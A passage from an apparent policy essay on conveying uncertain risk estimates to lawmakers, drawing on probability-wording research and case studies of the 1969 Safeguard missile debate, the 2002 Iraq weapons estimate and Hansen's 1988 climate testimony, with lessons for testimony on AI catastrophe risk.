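The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages. That matters for any international statement on AI, since *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers interpreted the IPCC's terms less consistently than British readers did, and strayed further from the official meanings.

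Still, 40% means that most people who had just read "greater than 90%" did not give a matching answer. They may have reported their own view of the climate instead of the authors', and one of the researchers did think that people's opinions affected their answers. The Illinois experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because volunteers' attitudes to the environment had no consistent relationship with how they read the terms. Another possibility is that people who are unsure what a sentence means choose answers nearer the middle of the slider.

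None of these groups saw numbers without words, so the experiments show that adding a number to a word helps, but they don't show whether the word itself helps. Budescu recommends keeping both because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. Budescu also recommends letting authors narrow the range when their evidence allows it. In the Illinois experiment, readers noticed when the printed range was narrower and gave narrower ranges themselves.

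Ho and colleagues asked Americans what each probability term meant to them, used the answers to set the ranges for a new scale, and then tested it on British and Australian answers from the large survey. Between 41% and 50% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's. Part of this gain is automatic, because the new range for "very likely", 75% to 100%, is wider than the IPCC's, which starts at 90%. The new scale is also vague because it follows ordinary usage so closely. One version starts "likely" at 40%, so an author could call an event likely when it will probably not happen.

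Numbers can be ambiguous too. Ho and colleagues point out that a listener can take "10%" as at least 10%, at most 10%, about 10% or exactly 10%. The event may also be vague. In the Illinois experiment, volunteers gave "likely" a higher value when it described a vague event, "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days", than when it described a more precise one, a rise in sea level of at most four metres. "Loss of control" resembles the vague event, so a percentage attached to it will be unclear until the speaker explains what would count.

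### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Witnesses often leave out a range because they fear it will make them look weak. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave readers facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, sometimes with a numerical range and sometimes with a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that a numerical range makes people less sure of the number, as it should, without reducing their trust in the source.

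*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 10,519 people in several countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not affect trust in its source.

A dam engineer who tells a council "2%, and the evidence fits anything from 0.5% to 10%" probably loses less trust than one who says "2%, but there is a lot of uncertainty". The range shows that someone has worked out how wrong the figure might be, while the vague warning could be an excuse for not doing so.

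It is less clear that the finding extends to AI catastrophe. The experiments mostly concerned quantities that statisticians measure, with error ranges that come from a known method, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe are uncertain mainly because experts disagree. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined dozens of experiments and found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none on audiences, while accounts of scientists disagreeing tended to have negative effects.

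An honest witness on AI can't avoid the disagreement among experts, but can explain it. A witness who says only that "experts disagree" leaves the committee to assume that anyone might be right. The witness could instead give the range of estimates, say what the people at each end believe about how fast AI will improve, and name a result that would bring their estimates closer together. The experiments in the review don't directly show whether this restores trust.

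People judge an adviser's apparent confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) asked 4,806 people in eleven studies to predict uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches, after hearing from advisers. People preferred advisers who seemed confident, but they did not mind advice that gave a probability or a range. When choosing between advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who claimed certainty. They responded well to "There is a 70% chance that the home team wins" but not to "I'm not sure, maybe 70%".

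This creates a problem for speakers who have low confidence in an estimate, because saying "10%" in a firm voice would please an audience but mislead it. They can instead be firm about what they do know, including how uncertain the estimate is. A witness might tell a committee, "I've reviewed the main surveys, and they don't justify any single figure. Most of the estimates I take seriously are between 1% and 20%, and I'd worry about anyone who told you they could be more precise."

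### When the forecast looks wrong

Even a well-calibrated expert will sometimes call an event unlikely and then see it happen. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) described geological hazards to people, gave them an expert's forecast and then told them that the unlikely outcome had occurred. Experts who had given the forecast in numbers, as either a single figure or a range, lost less credibility than those who had used words or mixed words with numbers.

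Jenkins and Harris offered an explanation in a 2021 paper, *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*. "Unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so the speaker seems to have been wrong when it does happen. "There is a small chance" can express the same probability but directs attention to the event happening. This may also reconcile Kent's worry with the surveys, because a reader may put "unlikely" at 33% when a psychologist asks for a number but still treat the word as a reason to relax.

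These results count against Budescu's advice to print words and numbers together, at least for rare dangers. Adding "unlikely" to "20%" may help a reader who dislikes percentages, but if the disaster happens, people may remember only the word. For a catastrophic risk, it is probably safer to give the number with a neutral phrase such as "a chance of".

The opposite mistake is to sound too sure. Tenney and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, had people judge witnesses in a legal case. Confident witnesses seemed more believable at first. Once an error came to light, witnesses who had been confident about the mistaken detail lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it, and could end up less believable.

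*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney et al., 2019) found that people who had expressed too much confidence in words were judged less favorably once others learned how they had performed. But people who had conveyed it through posture and tone of voice mostly were not, unless they had clearly tied it to a claim that could turn out false.

In both studies the audience soon learned who was right. A legislator who hears in 2026 that catastrophe is certain by 2050, or impossible, will probably have left office before anyone can check. Witnesses who are overconfident about AI catastrophe therefore face little of the penalty that Tenney's witnesses did. A committee can restore some of that penalty by asking each witness for a few forecasts that will resolve within a year or two, such as how the next generation of models will perform on a named test, and by reading the answers back at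 the next hearing. The tournament's results suggest that accurate short-term forecasts would not prove a witness right about catastrophe, but witnesses who expect their forecasts to be checked have a reason not to claim more confidence than they have.

### How officials compare with the public

Most of these experiments used members of the public. After the 2014 study appeared, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, saw no reason to change the terms, because officials from 195 countries had understood them and none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the officials understood the terms, since Kent's colleagues had not objected to "serious possibility" either, and each thought the meaning was obvious.

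Professional readers have done poorly on direct tests. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in Kent's time and found general agreement on "probable" but none on "possible". Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well various percentages matched each term. On average, the analysts thought 23% the best match for "remote chance", which the American scale puts at 1–5%, and 19% the best match for "very unlikely". They also barely distinguished "very likely" from "almost certainly".

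Averages can exaggerate this, since the answers for "remote chance" varied widely and a few analysts may have misread the task. But Ho and colleagues found that only 53% of the judgements made by 27 British analysts matched the American scale, and 56% matched Britain's own. Analysts use these words for a living, so there is little reason to expect a city councillor to do better.

Numbers affect officials' decisions too, and can make them more cautious, although critics tend to fear the opposite. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals proposals for risky actions, describing the chances to some in words and to others in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the action and more interested in gathering information. When the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves,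 however, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. A committee chair who asks every member for a personal P(doom) may therefore make them too sure of their views.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by development banks to estimate the effect of an aid programme, then revise their estimates after seeing the results of a study. Participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. If the same is true of AI, officials will give more weight to a reassuring safety test than to an alarming one of equal quality, and they may read a confidence interval without using it. A witness who wants a wide range to influence officials should explain what it implies,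 for instance that the risk could be small enough to ignore or large enough to justify delaying a release.

Elected politicians may be even more susceptible than the public to some of these effects. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer and colleagues (2018) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with citizens in decision experiments. The politicians' choices about risk depended strongly on whether the same outcomes were presented as gains or losses, and they favored whichever option was described as the status quo more than citizens did. The IPCC's guidance recommends stating both the chance of an outcome and the chance of avoiding it, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. A witness testifying about AI could likewise tell a committee that a 5% chance of catastrophe is a 95% chance of avoiding one.

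No experiment described here showed legislators an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. The findings on comprehension probably still apply, because they hold across countries and among trained analysts. The findings on trust are a less reliable guide, because legislators have party positions, donors' interests and earlier votes to defend. Ho and colleagues note that people interpret probability phrases to fit the conclusions they already prefer. An opponent of regulation can take "unlikely" to mean "no", while a supporter can take it to mean "it might happen". "One in five" is harder to reinterpret this way, though a determined legislator can still dismiss the person who said it.

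### Statements about AI

Newer experiments on AI messages mostly measure concern or willingness to act. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. This finding is useful to a witness who has heard that raising catastrophic risk will draw attention away from all other problems.

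Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a more discouraging result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group, while jobs and children mobilised them most. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Yet in polls they cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control. People who are not mobilised may therefore still accept that the risk is real but have no idea what to do about it.

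Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about everyday harms to create public demand for regulation. An expert witness, however, has a duty to answer the committee's questions. If members ask how likely a catastrophe is, an answer about teenagers and chatbots may hold their attention better, but they still won't know the witness's estimate.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than a hundred experts contribute to it, and some thirty governments back it. Its 2026 edition does not use a defined likelihood scale like those in the table above. It marks weak evidence in ordinary prose, describing it as limited or mixed, pointing out what researchers have not yet studied and noting where experts disagree. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may adopt useless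 measures if they act on early evidence but may be unprepared if they wait for stronger evidence.

The January 2025 edition took this approach to loss of control, the most serious risk. It reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw it as a risk of modest likelihood that deserved attention because of its severity. This wording is honest about the disagreement and fits the IPCC's practice of withholding a likelihood when evidence is limited and agreement is low. But "some" could mean three experts or three hundred, and "modest likelihood" could hide as wide a spread of odds as "serious possibility" did in 1951.

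The writers could tell officials more while remaining cautious. For the broader question of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, they could report both the median and the mean from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, explain why the two differ so much, and state the survey's low response rate.

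## Defence: how caveats were lost on the way to Congress

Lawmakers rarely hear an estimate from the person who worked it out. Officials summarise it, other officials quote the summary, and reporters quote those officials. This process is unusually well documented for two American defence debates, because investigators later traced who had said what.

### The Safeguard missile defence, 1969

In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles to protect America's force of about 1,000 Minuteman nuclear missiles in underground silos. The Senate had to decide whether to fund it. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported Safeguard, calculated that only 5% of the silos would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst who opposed it, put the figure at 25% or more.

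Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, remarked that the calculation needed only high school mathematics, and that both men would have got the same answer from the same assumptions. They disagreed about the accuracy of Soviet warheads, the strength of the silos and the tactics the Soviets would use. The most important tactic was "reprogramming", in which the attacker notices that a missile has failed and quickly aims another at the same silo.

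A simplified calculation shows how much depended on whether the Soviets could replace failed warheads. Suppose each Soviet SS-9 missile carries three warheads, one warhead in five fails, and a working warhead destroys its silo 95% of the time. The three warheads and the 95% come from the debate, but the failure rate is made up. With 420 missiles, the Soviets have 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos. If they can't replace failures, 260 silos get two warheads and 740 get one. A silo with one warhead has a 24% chance of surviving (1 − 0.8 × 0.95), and a silo with two has a 6% chance, so about 19% survive overall. If the Soviets can replace every failure, 1,250 warheads are enough to land a working one on each silo, and only 5% survive.

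| SS-9 missiles | Silos surviving, failures not replaced | Silos surviving, every failure replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32% | 32% |
| 420 | 19% | 5% |
| 500 | 15% | 4% |

Reducing the 95% to 87% raises the 19% to 25%. Two debatable assumptions can therefore produce the whole gap between 5% and 25%.

The evidence for reprogramming was thin. Wohlstetter told senators that there were "very familiar, well-known methods" of reprogramming. Rathjens replied that he knew of no basis for believing the Soviets used it, and doubted that the Americans did. The Pentagon had considered a version for Minuteman and rejected it. Doty thought the Soviets would have needed extensive tests, firing many missiles at once, before they could rely on it.

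The number of Soviet missiles was also uncertain. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said that possibly "fewer than 100" American missiles would survive in 1975. According to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969), his estimate assumed 500 SS-9s, because intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could build that many by 1975. It had just over 200 at the time. It is reasonable to base a worst case on what a country could build, but a senator could easily have taken the 500 for a forecast.

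Rathjens also told the Senate Armed Services Committee something more important than his 25% figure. He said that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some point in the 1970s, and that whenever that happened, Safeguard would "buy us very, very little". Wohlstetter largely avoided the question of whether Safeguard would work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky complained to the same committee that the attention given to the conflicting calculations had distracted from the main issue. Senators had to vote on whether to buy Safeguard, but the two experts' dispute was about how badly the silos needed protection.

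Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised three presidents and had taken no public part in the debate, later explained why the second question was harder for Safeguard's supporters. If the Soviets had few SS-9s, enough Minutemen would survive without a defence, and if they had many, they would overwhelm Safeguard. The system would be useful only between those two levels. If the levels were, say, 10% apart, the Soviets could hardly have built a force of the right size even if they had tried. Doty made a similar point about the 500 missiles, which he considered the best possible number for Safeguard's case.

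Officials also overstated what their advisers had told them. Foster said the O'Neill committee, a panel of outside experts, had reported that Safeguard's equipment would do the job the Defense Department wanted. According to *Invoking the Experts*, Sidney Drell, who had sat on the panel, objected that it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it.

The administration won the critical vote in August 1969 by 51 to 50. The Soviets never attacked, so events did not settle the argument over 5% and 25%, but they did test some of the assumptions. Both calculations required Soviet missiles with independently aimed warheads, yet three years after the forecast, the Federation of American Scientists knew of no Soviet test of one. The Defense Department conceded in 1970 that the threat could outgrow Safeguard. The one completed site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress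 voted almost immediately to close it.

### The inquiry into the witnesses

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), a professional body for people who apply mathematics to practical decisions, to examine his opponents' conduct. Unlike Wohlstetter, they were not members, and they declined to take part. ORSA appointed a committee of six and published its report in September 1971.

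The report opened with about ten pages of guidelines, which even some of its critics admired. In one, the committee told analysts to check how much their results change when the assumptions and inputs change. In an appendix on the missile debate, it said supporters of a defence should have to prove that without it the surviving American forces, including bombers and submarines, would be too weak to deter an attack, and that with it they would be strong enough.

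These are good standards for any expert witness. A witness who followed the guideline on assumptions would have given senators something like the table above, with the two disputed assumptions labelled. Senators would then not have had to choose between Wohlstetter and Rathjens on trust.

The committee applied its standards unevenly. It spent most of the 63-page appendix on errors by Safeguard's opponents. According to *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, the committee found Rathjens guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards". Some of the errors it attributed to him were real. For example, he had accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviets could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had apparently allowed for 15% of failures that they couldn't replace. But Wohlstetter had offered no analysis to show that such replacement, known as reprogramming, was feasible,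 and the committee did not criticise him for this. Instead, it supplied nine pages of its own on how the Soviets might do it.

The committee was much stricter with Panofsky, who doubted that the Soviets could use exploding warheads to keep Minuteman missiles in their silos while destroying American bombers. It wanted doubters to consider all reasonable tactics and show that none would work. In a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), Garwin argued that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since nobody had yet proposed one reasonable tactic. He also pointed out that the committee had overlooked a plain misstatement by Foster. Foster told senators he had discussed Safeguard with the president's science advisers before the decision, but he had brought it to them three days after Nixon announced it.

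The largest omission was whether Safeguard would work. The committee acknowledged, in under two pages near the end of the appendix, that the administration seemed to have avoided this question. Leslie Edie, ORSA's vice president, replied to critics that the committee had to limit its task somehow, and that a professional society may criticise bad work by outsiders, as statisticians had criticised Alfred Kinsey's research on sex. Both points are fair, but the committee had limited itself to the question Wohlstetter asked it to consider, on which his side was also strongest.

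The report also drew procedural objections. The Federation of American Scientists, which firmly opposed Safeguard, reported that ORSA's council had voted eight to five to release it, and that two of the eight had helped draft it. The federation also reported that one committee member had been a Defense Department official during the debate and had once lost a position at another institute because of Rathjens. Doty found that reactions to the report followed people's views on the missile system almost perfectly, which suggests that the report persuaded hardly anyone.

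Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated ORSA and predicted that experts would be more careful before congressional committees. Doty agreed that some might do their calculations more carefully, but expected fewer to volunteer to testify. An inquiry into AI testimony would also risk discouraging experts from testifying if one side could choose the question.

### One judgement about Iraq, 2002

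In September 2002, as President George W. Bush sought authority to use force against Iraq, Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such an estimate is the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, which finished this one in under three weeks. It covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its best documented dispute was over aluminium tubes.

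Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Department of Energy specialists, who knew centrifuges best, thought they were probably casings for artillery rockets. Iraq was already known to make a rocket from tubes of the same alloy and size.

| Stage | What listeners learned about the tubes | What happened to the qualifiers |
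|---|---|---|
| Classified estimate, 1 October 2002 | Most agencies saw Iraq's purchases, including the tubes, as "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort | The Energy Department's disagreement appeared beside the judgement. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented at length |
| Public paper, 4 October | Most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but some thought they were for conventional weapons | The disagreement survived, but not the names of the agencies that disagreed |
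| Bush's speech in Cincinnati, 7 October | Iraq had tried to buy tubes and other equipment "needed for gas centrifuges" | The disagreement was gone |
| Colin Powell at the United Nations, 5 February 2003 | Most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges | The disagreement returned, credited to "other experts" and the Iraqis themselves |

The public paper left out the agencies' names. A reader who knew that "some" meant the government's centrifuge specialists would have given the disagreement far more weight. The Energy Department accepted on other grounds that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but the State Department's bureau considered the evidence inadequate to support even that. The public paper omitted the bureau's view.

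The public paper dropped other qualifiers too. In the classified estimate, the agencies wrote "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public paper cut "we judge" and began the sentence with "Iraq has continued", presenting a judgement as a fact. The agencies also admitted in the classified estimate that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, which they put at 100 to 500 tons. The public paper kept an estimate of a few hundred tons but left out the admission. By February, Powell was calling 100 to 500 tons a "conservative estimate".

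The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* concluded that removing these caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. But the committee also found that most of the main judgements in the classified estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, and that the information on the tubes indicated that they were for rockets. It described "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the old uncertainties forward, so caveats were being lost before anyone wrote for the public.

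The commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported to Bush in 2005, found the same problem in the president's daily intelligence briefs, which few people see. The briefs were more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate, and their headlines and constant repetition made a few weak sources look like many.

Members of Congress could have read the dissents in the classified estimate before they voted on 10 and 11 October. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary. In a 2008 report, the Senate committee concluded that the administration's statements on Iraq's nuclear programme had generally matched the agencies' estimates but had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed.

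After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme after 1991. They concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. The specialists' objections were available at the time, but most members of Congress never weighed them before voting. That is a stronger criticism than the estimate's being wrong, which doesn't by itself show that it was unreasonable.

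Britain had a similar failure. Lord Butler's 2004 *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 took its judgements to the outer limits of the intelligence and left out warnings about how limited that intelligence was. The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original intelligence report seemed to concern short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier omitted this, and some newspapers took the claim to refer to missiles.

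### What the reforms changed

In 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required standards for analysis, which became Directive 203. The agencies also began to review their sources more carefully before approving an estimate, and to include a page explaining the estimate's terms. Britain appointed a head of profession for intelligence analysts and later adopted a common scale of probability words.

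A November 2007 estimate on Iran was an early test of the reforms. This time the published judgements closely followed the classified ones, including the confidence levels and a disagreement between agencies. The first sentence expressed "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote explained that "programme" meant weapons design and secret uranium work, not the enrichment that Iran carried out openly, although enrichment is the hardest part of making a bomb. Headlines reported the halt. Under the reforms, the caveat had reached the public text, but the analysts had put it in a footnote that few readers saw.

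### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Better wording is of little use if the forecasts are poor. In the 1960s and early 1970s, American defence secretaries gave Congress 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, each as a range. The true number fell inside the range nine times, or 18%, and above it the other 42. In 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned Congress that recent forecasts of Soviet missiles had been too high. The analysts may have been so keen to avoid repeating that error that their forecasts were too low for years.

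More recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against what happened. The analysts were very well calibrated and good at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Few forecasts were safe guesses between 40% and 60%. The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy.

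These results show that intelligence analysts can be calibrated about world events, even though the Iraq estimate might suggest otherwise. But the results cover only one country's analysts and questions that were resolved soon enough to check. They also measure only what analysts wrote, which legislators may understand differently.

The reforms only partly affect what legislators learn. Directive 203 binds analysts, but not a president giving a speech or a cabinet member answering questions, and the disagreement over the tubes was left out of a speech. Rules on wording also can't make senators read past the summary.

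In 1972 Doty proposed strengthening the committees. Each would hire a small, balanced panel of technical consultants for a two-year session. The consultants would stay out of public debate on the subject. They would help choose witnesses, question them at the hearing, demand written answers to unresolved questions and then give the committee their own assessment. Such a panel could have asked Wohlstetter what his 5% figure would be without reprogramming. In 2002, with access to the classified estimate, it could have told senators which experts "some" referred to.

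## Climate: one strong witness and a panel's cautious consensus

Congress learned about global warming from two very different sources. James Hansen, a government scientist, told senators in 1988 that it had already begun. The IPCC, which two United Nations bodies set up the same year, publishes summaries that governments approve line by line.

### Hansen's 99 percent

Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which had built one of the early climate models. He testified to the Senate energy committee on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and in a week when temperatures in Washington passed 100°F. The transcript, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), shows that he was more certain of some claims than of others.

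| Claim | How sure Hansen was |
|---|---|
| The recent warming is a real trend, not chance | "99 percent confidence" |
| The greenhouse effect is causing it | "A high degree of confidence", with no number |
| The greenhouse effect makes heatwaves and droughts more likely in the Southeast and Midwest | There is evidence, from a model that is "an imperfect tool" |
| The greenhouse effect caused the 1988 drought | "We cannot blame a specific drought" on it |

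Hansen got the 99% by comparing the warming with normal yearly variation. The world was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average. In a draft memoir chapter, *1988* (Hansen, 2021), he explains that the temperature typically differs from its average by 0.13°C in a year, so the warming was about three times the usual fluctuation. He put the probability of that happening by chance at about 1%.

The step from 1% to "99 percent confidence" is less secure than it sounds, because Hansen had estimated how often such warming would appear if there were no trend, not the chance that there was no trend. Suppose a senator had thought a trend only 10% likely beforehand, and that a real trend would produce this much warming half the time. The senator should then have moved to about 85%, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85. A senator who started at 50% should have moved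 to 98%. Hansen had good physical reasons to expect a trend, so his figure could reasonably be higher than the first senator's, but his confidence rested partly on those reasons.

Reporters soon attached the 99% figure to other claims. The story reprinted in the Associated Press' *AP Was There* (2018) correctly said that Hansen did not blame the drought on the greenhouse effect. But it also said there was only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases for rising temperatures, which applied his figure for the warming trend to its cause. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the same mistake while defending Hansen to a House subcommittee in May 1989, in testimony reprinted in *Global Warming*. Twenty years after the hearing, Craig (2008), in Columbia University's magazine, described Hansen as 99% certain that pollution was causing droughts and heatwaves.

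Hansen recalls in his memoir that most news stories said he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. He tried to correct this on a Sunday news programme, using two large dice to show that warming changes the odds of a hot summer without causing any particular one. His testimony had not made this point vivid. One die had two red faces, for the one-in-three chance of a hot summer between 1951 and 1980, and the other had four, for the chance at the end of the twentieth century.

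Hansen caused some of the confusion himself. He gave a number for only one claim, so people were bound to repeat that one. In the middle of a drought, he also described how a slow-warming Atlantic might bring heat and drought to the Midwest. He later called this a mistake because his model was not good enough for regional detail. Better models eventually showed the ocean off the East Coast warming faster than average. After the hearing, he also told reporters it was time to "stop waffling so much".

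### What colleagues objected to

Other scientists attacked the version they had read about. When Kevin Trenberth and colleagues traced the drought to unusual temperatures in the Pacific, the press ran headlines saying the greenhouse effect had not caused it. Schneider called the resulting debate artificial, since he knew of no qualified atmospheric scientist who had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect.

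Scientists also disagreed about the evidence. Schneider himself thought it would take another decade or two of data to establish that the greenhouse signal had clearly emerged. At a workshop in May 1989, one scientist told *Science* magazine's Richard Kerr that Hansen was "telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Another said that in a secret ballot most of those present would agree that greenhouse warming was probably there. "Probably" is weaker than Hansen's "high degree of confidence", so his critics were not necessarily hiding their views. But a senator who heard only their public caveats would have thought them more doubtful than they were.

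Hansen was less candid with his colleagues. The weather forecaster Jerome Namias was furious about the drought remarks, and a friend asked Hansen for a clarification to read at a National Academy of Sciences meeting. Hansen thought Namias was partly right but refused, in part because admitting even a minor flaw might cast doubt on the whole testimony. A short correction would probably have done him less harm than the year of argument that followed.

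### Three scenarios, and the one Congress saw later

Hansen's model also projected future warming under three scenarios for greenhouse gas growth. Growth kept accelerating in scenario A, continued at a roughly steady pace in B, and stopped by 2000 in C. The published paper said A "must eventually be on the high side of reality" and called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". In his spoken statement to the Senate, Hansen called A "business as usual" and did not mention that B might be the most plausible.

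*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared these and other old projections with the temperatures that followed. Its skill score is 1 for a perfect projection and 0 for one no better than assuming no warming. Each projection was scored twice, first on temperature alone and then on warming per unit of forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. The second score separates the model's physics from the emissions assumed.

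| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill after allowing for actual forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Scenario B overestimated warming by about 54%. Much of that came from forcing that grew 27% faster than it really did, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family that includes chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Hansen's model may still have been somewhat too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* suggests that 3.6°C would probably have matched better. (C's low second score mostly reflects a limit of the method, which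 works poorly when forcing stops rising.)

In July 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels gave the House Small Business Committee a much harsher verdict on Hansen's forecast, calling it "an astounding failure". In testimony published by the Cato Institute (1998), he said that Hansen's model had "predicted" a rise of 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997, when surface records showed 0.11°C. The 0.45°C figure came from scenario A, and Michaels left out scenarios B and C.

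Michaels later defended this choice by noting that Hansen had called scenario A "business as usual". The pseudonymous blogger dana1981 (2012), in *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 1*, concedes that the label was poor. But CFCs accounted for three-quarters of the difference in forcing between A and B over that decade, and countries had agreed in 1987 to cut them. The forcing from actual emissions was slightly below even that in scenario C. Michaels had therefore tested the model using a scenario that did not occur, and the committee had no way to know this.

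As with the 500 SS-9s in the missile debate, a worst case was presented as a forecast, this time by an opponent. Hansen could have made this harder by telling senators which scenario he thought most likely when he presented them. Witnesses who give separate risks for slow and rapid AI progress should likewise say which pace they think more likely, or someone will eventually quote the rapid figure as their prediction.

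### Caveats that Hansen did not write

In 1989 the White House added caveats to Hansen's testimony, whereas it later cut caveats from the intelligence on Iraq. Hansen was due to testify on 8 May to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, reviewed his written statement first.

OMB inserted a paragraph that began "Again, I must stress" and described Hansen's results as "estimates from evolving computer models and not as reliable predictions". It added that the human share of the growth in greenhouse gases was scientifically unknown. It also rewrote a sentence on policy to favour only measures worth taking for other reasons. Hansen objected, but OMB agreed only to exempt CFCs, which have no natural source, from the claim about greenhouse gases.

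On the evening of Friday 5 May, Hansen faxed the changes to Gore and suggested that Gore ask him about the first one. Gore put him in touch with the *New York Times*, which ran the story on its front page on the morning of the hearing. "It distresses me that they put words in my mouth," Hansen told the paper, and the Los Angeles Times repeated the remark in *Gore Charges Censorship by White House*. In *Climate Surprises* (1989), the hearing transcript, Gore asks Hansen why he directly contradicted himself, and Hansen replies that he did not write the paragraph. OMB confirmed on the day of the hearing that it had altered the testimony, according to All Our Yesterdays' *May 8, 1989* (2026).

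OMB had some grounds for doubting the models. A comment in The Christian Science Monitor, *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games*, condemned the edits but also argued that Hansen was claiming more certainty than the science warranted. OMB could have sent a witness to argue that. Instead it made Hansen appear to hold a view he rejected, although his statement already warned that it represented neither NASA policy nor a scientific consensus. Like a false claim, a false caveat misleads a committee, and it is harder to spot because it looks like modesty.

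The exposure helped Hansen's cause, but reporters covered the censorship instead of the point he had wanted to explain, that warming would intensify heavy rain as well as drought. Within the week the administration said it would seek a climate treaty, a shift Hansen credits largely to pressure from Gore.

### The missing ice in the 2007 report

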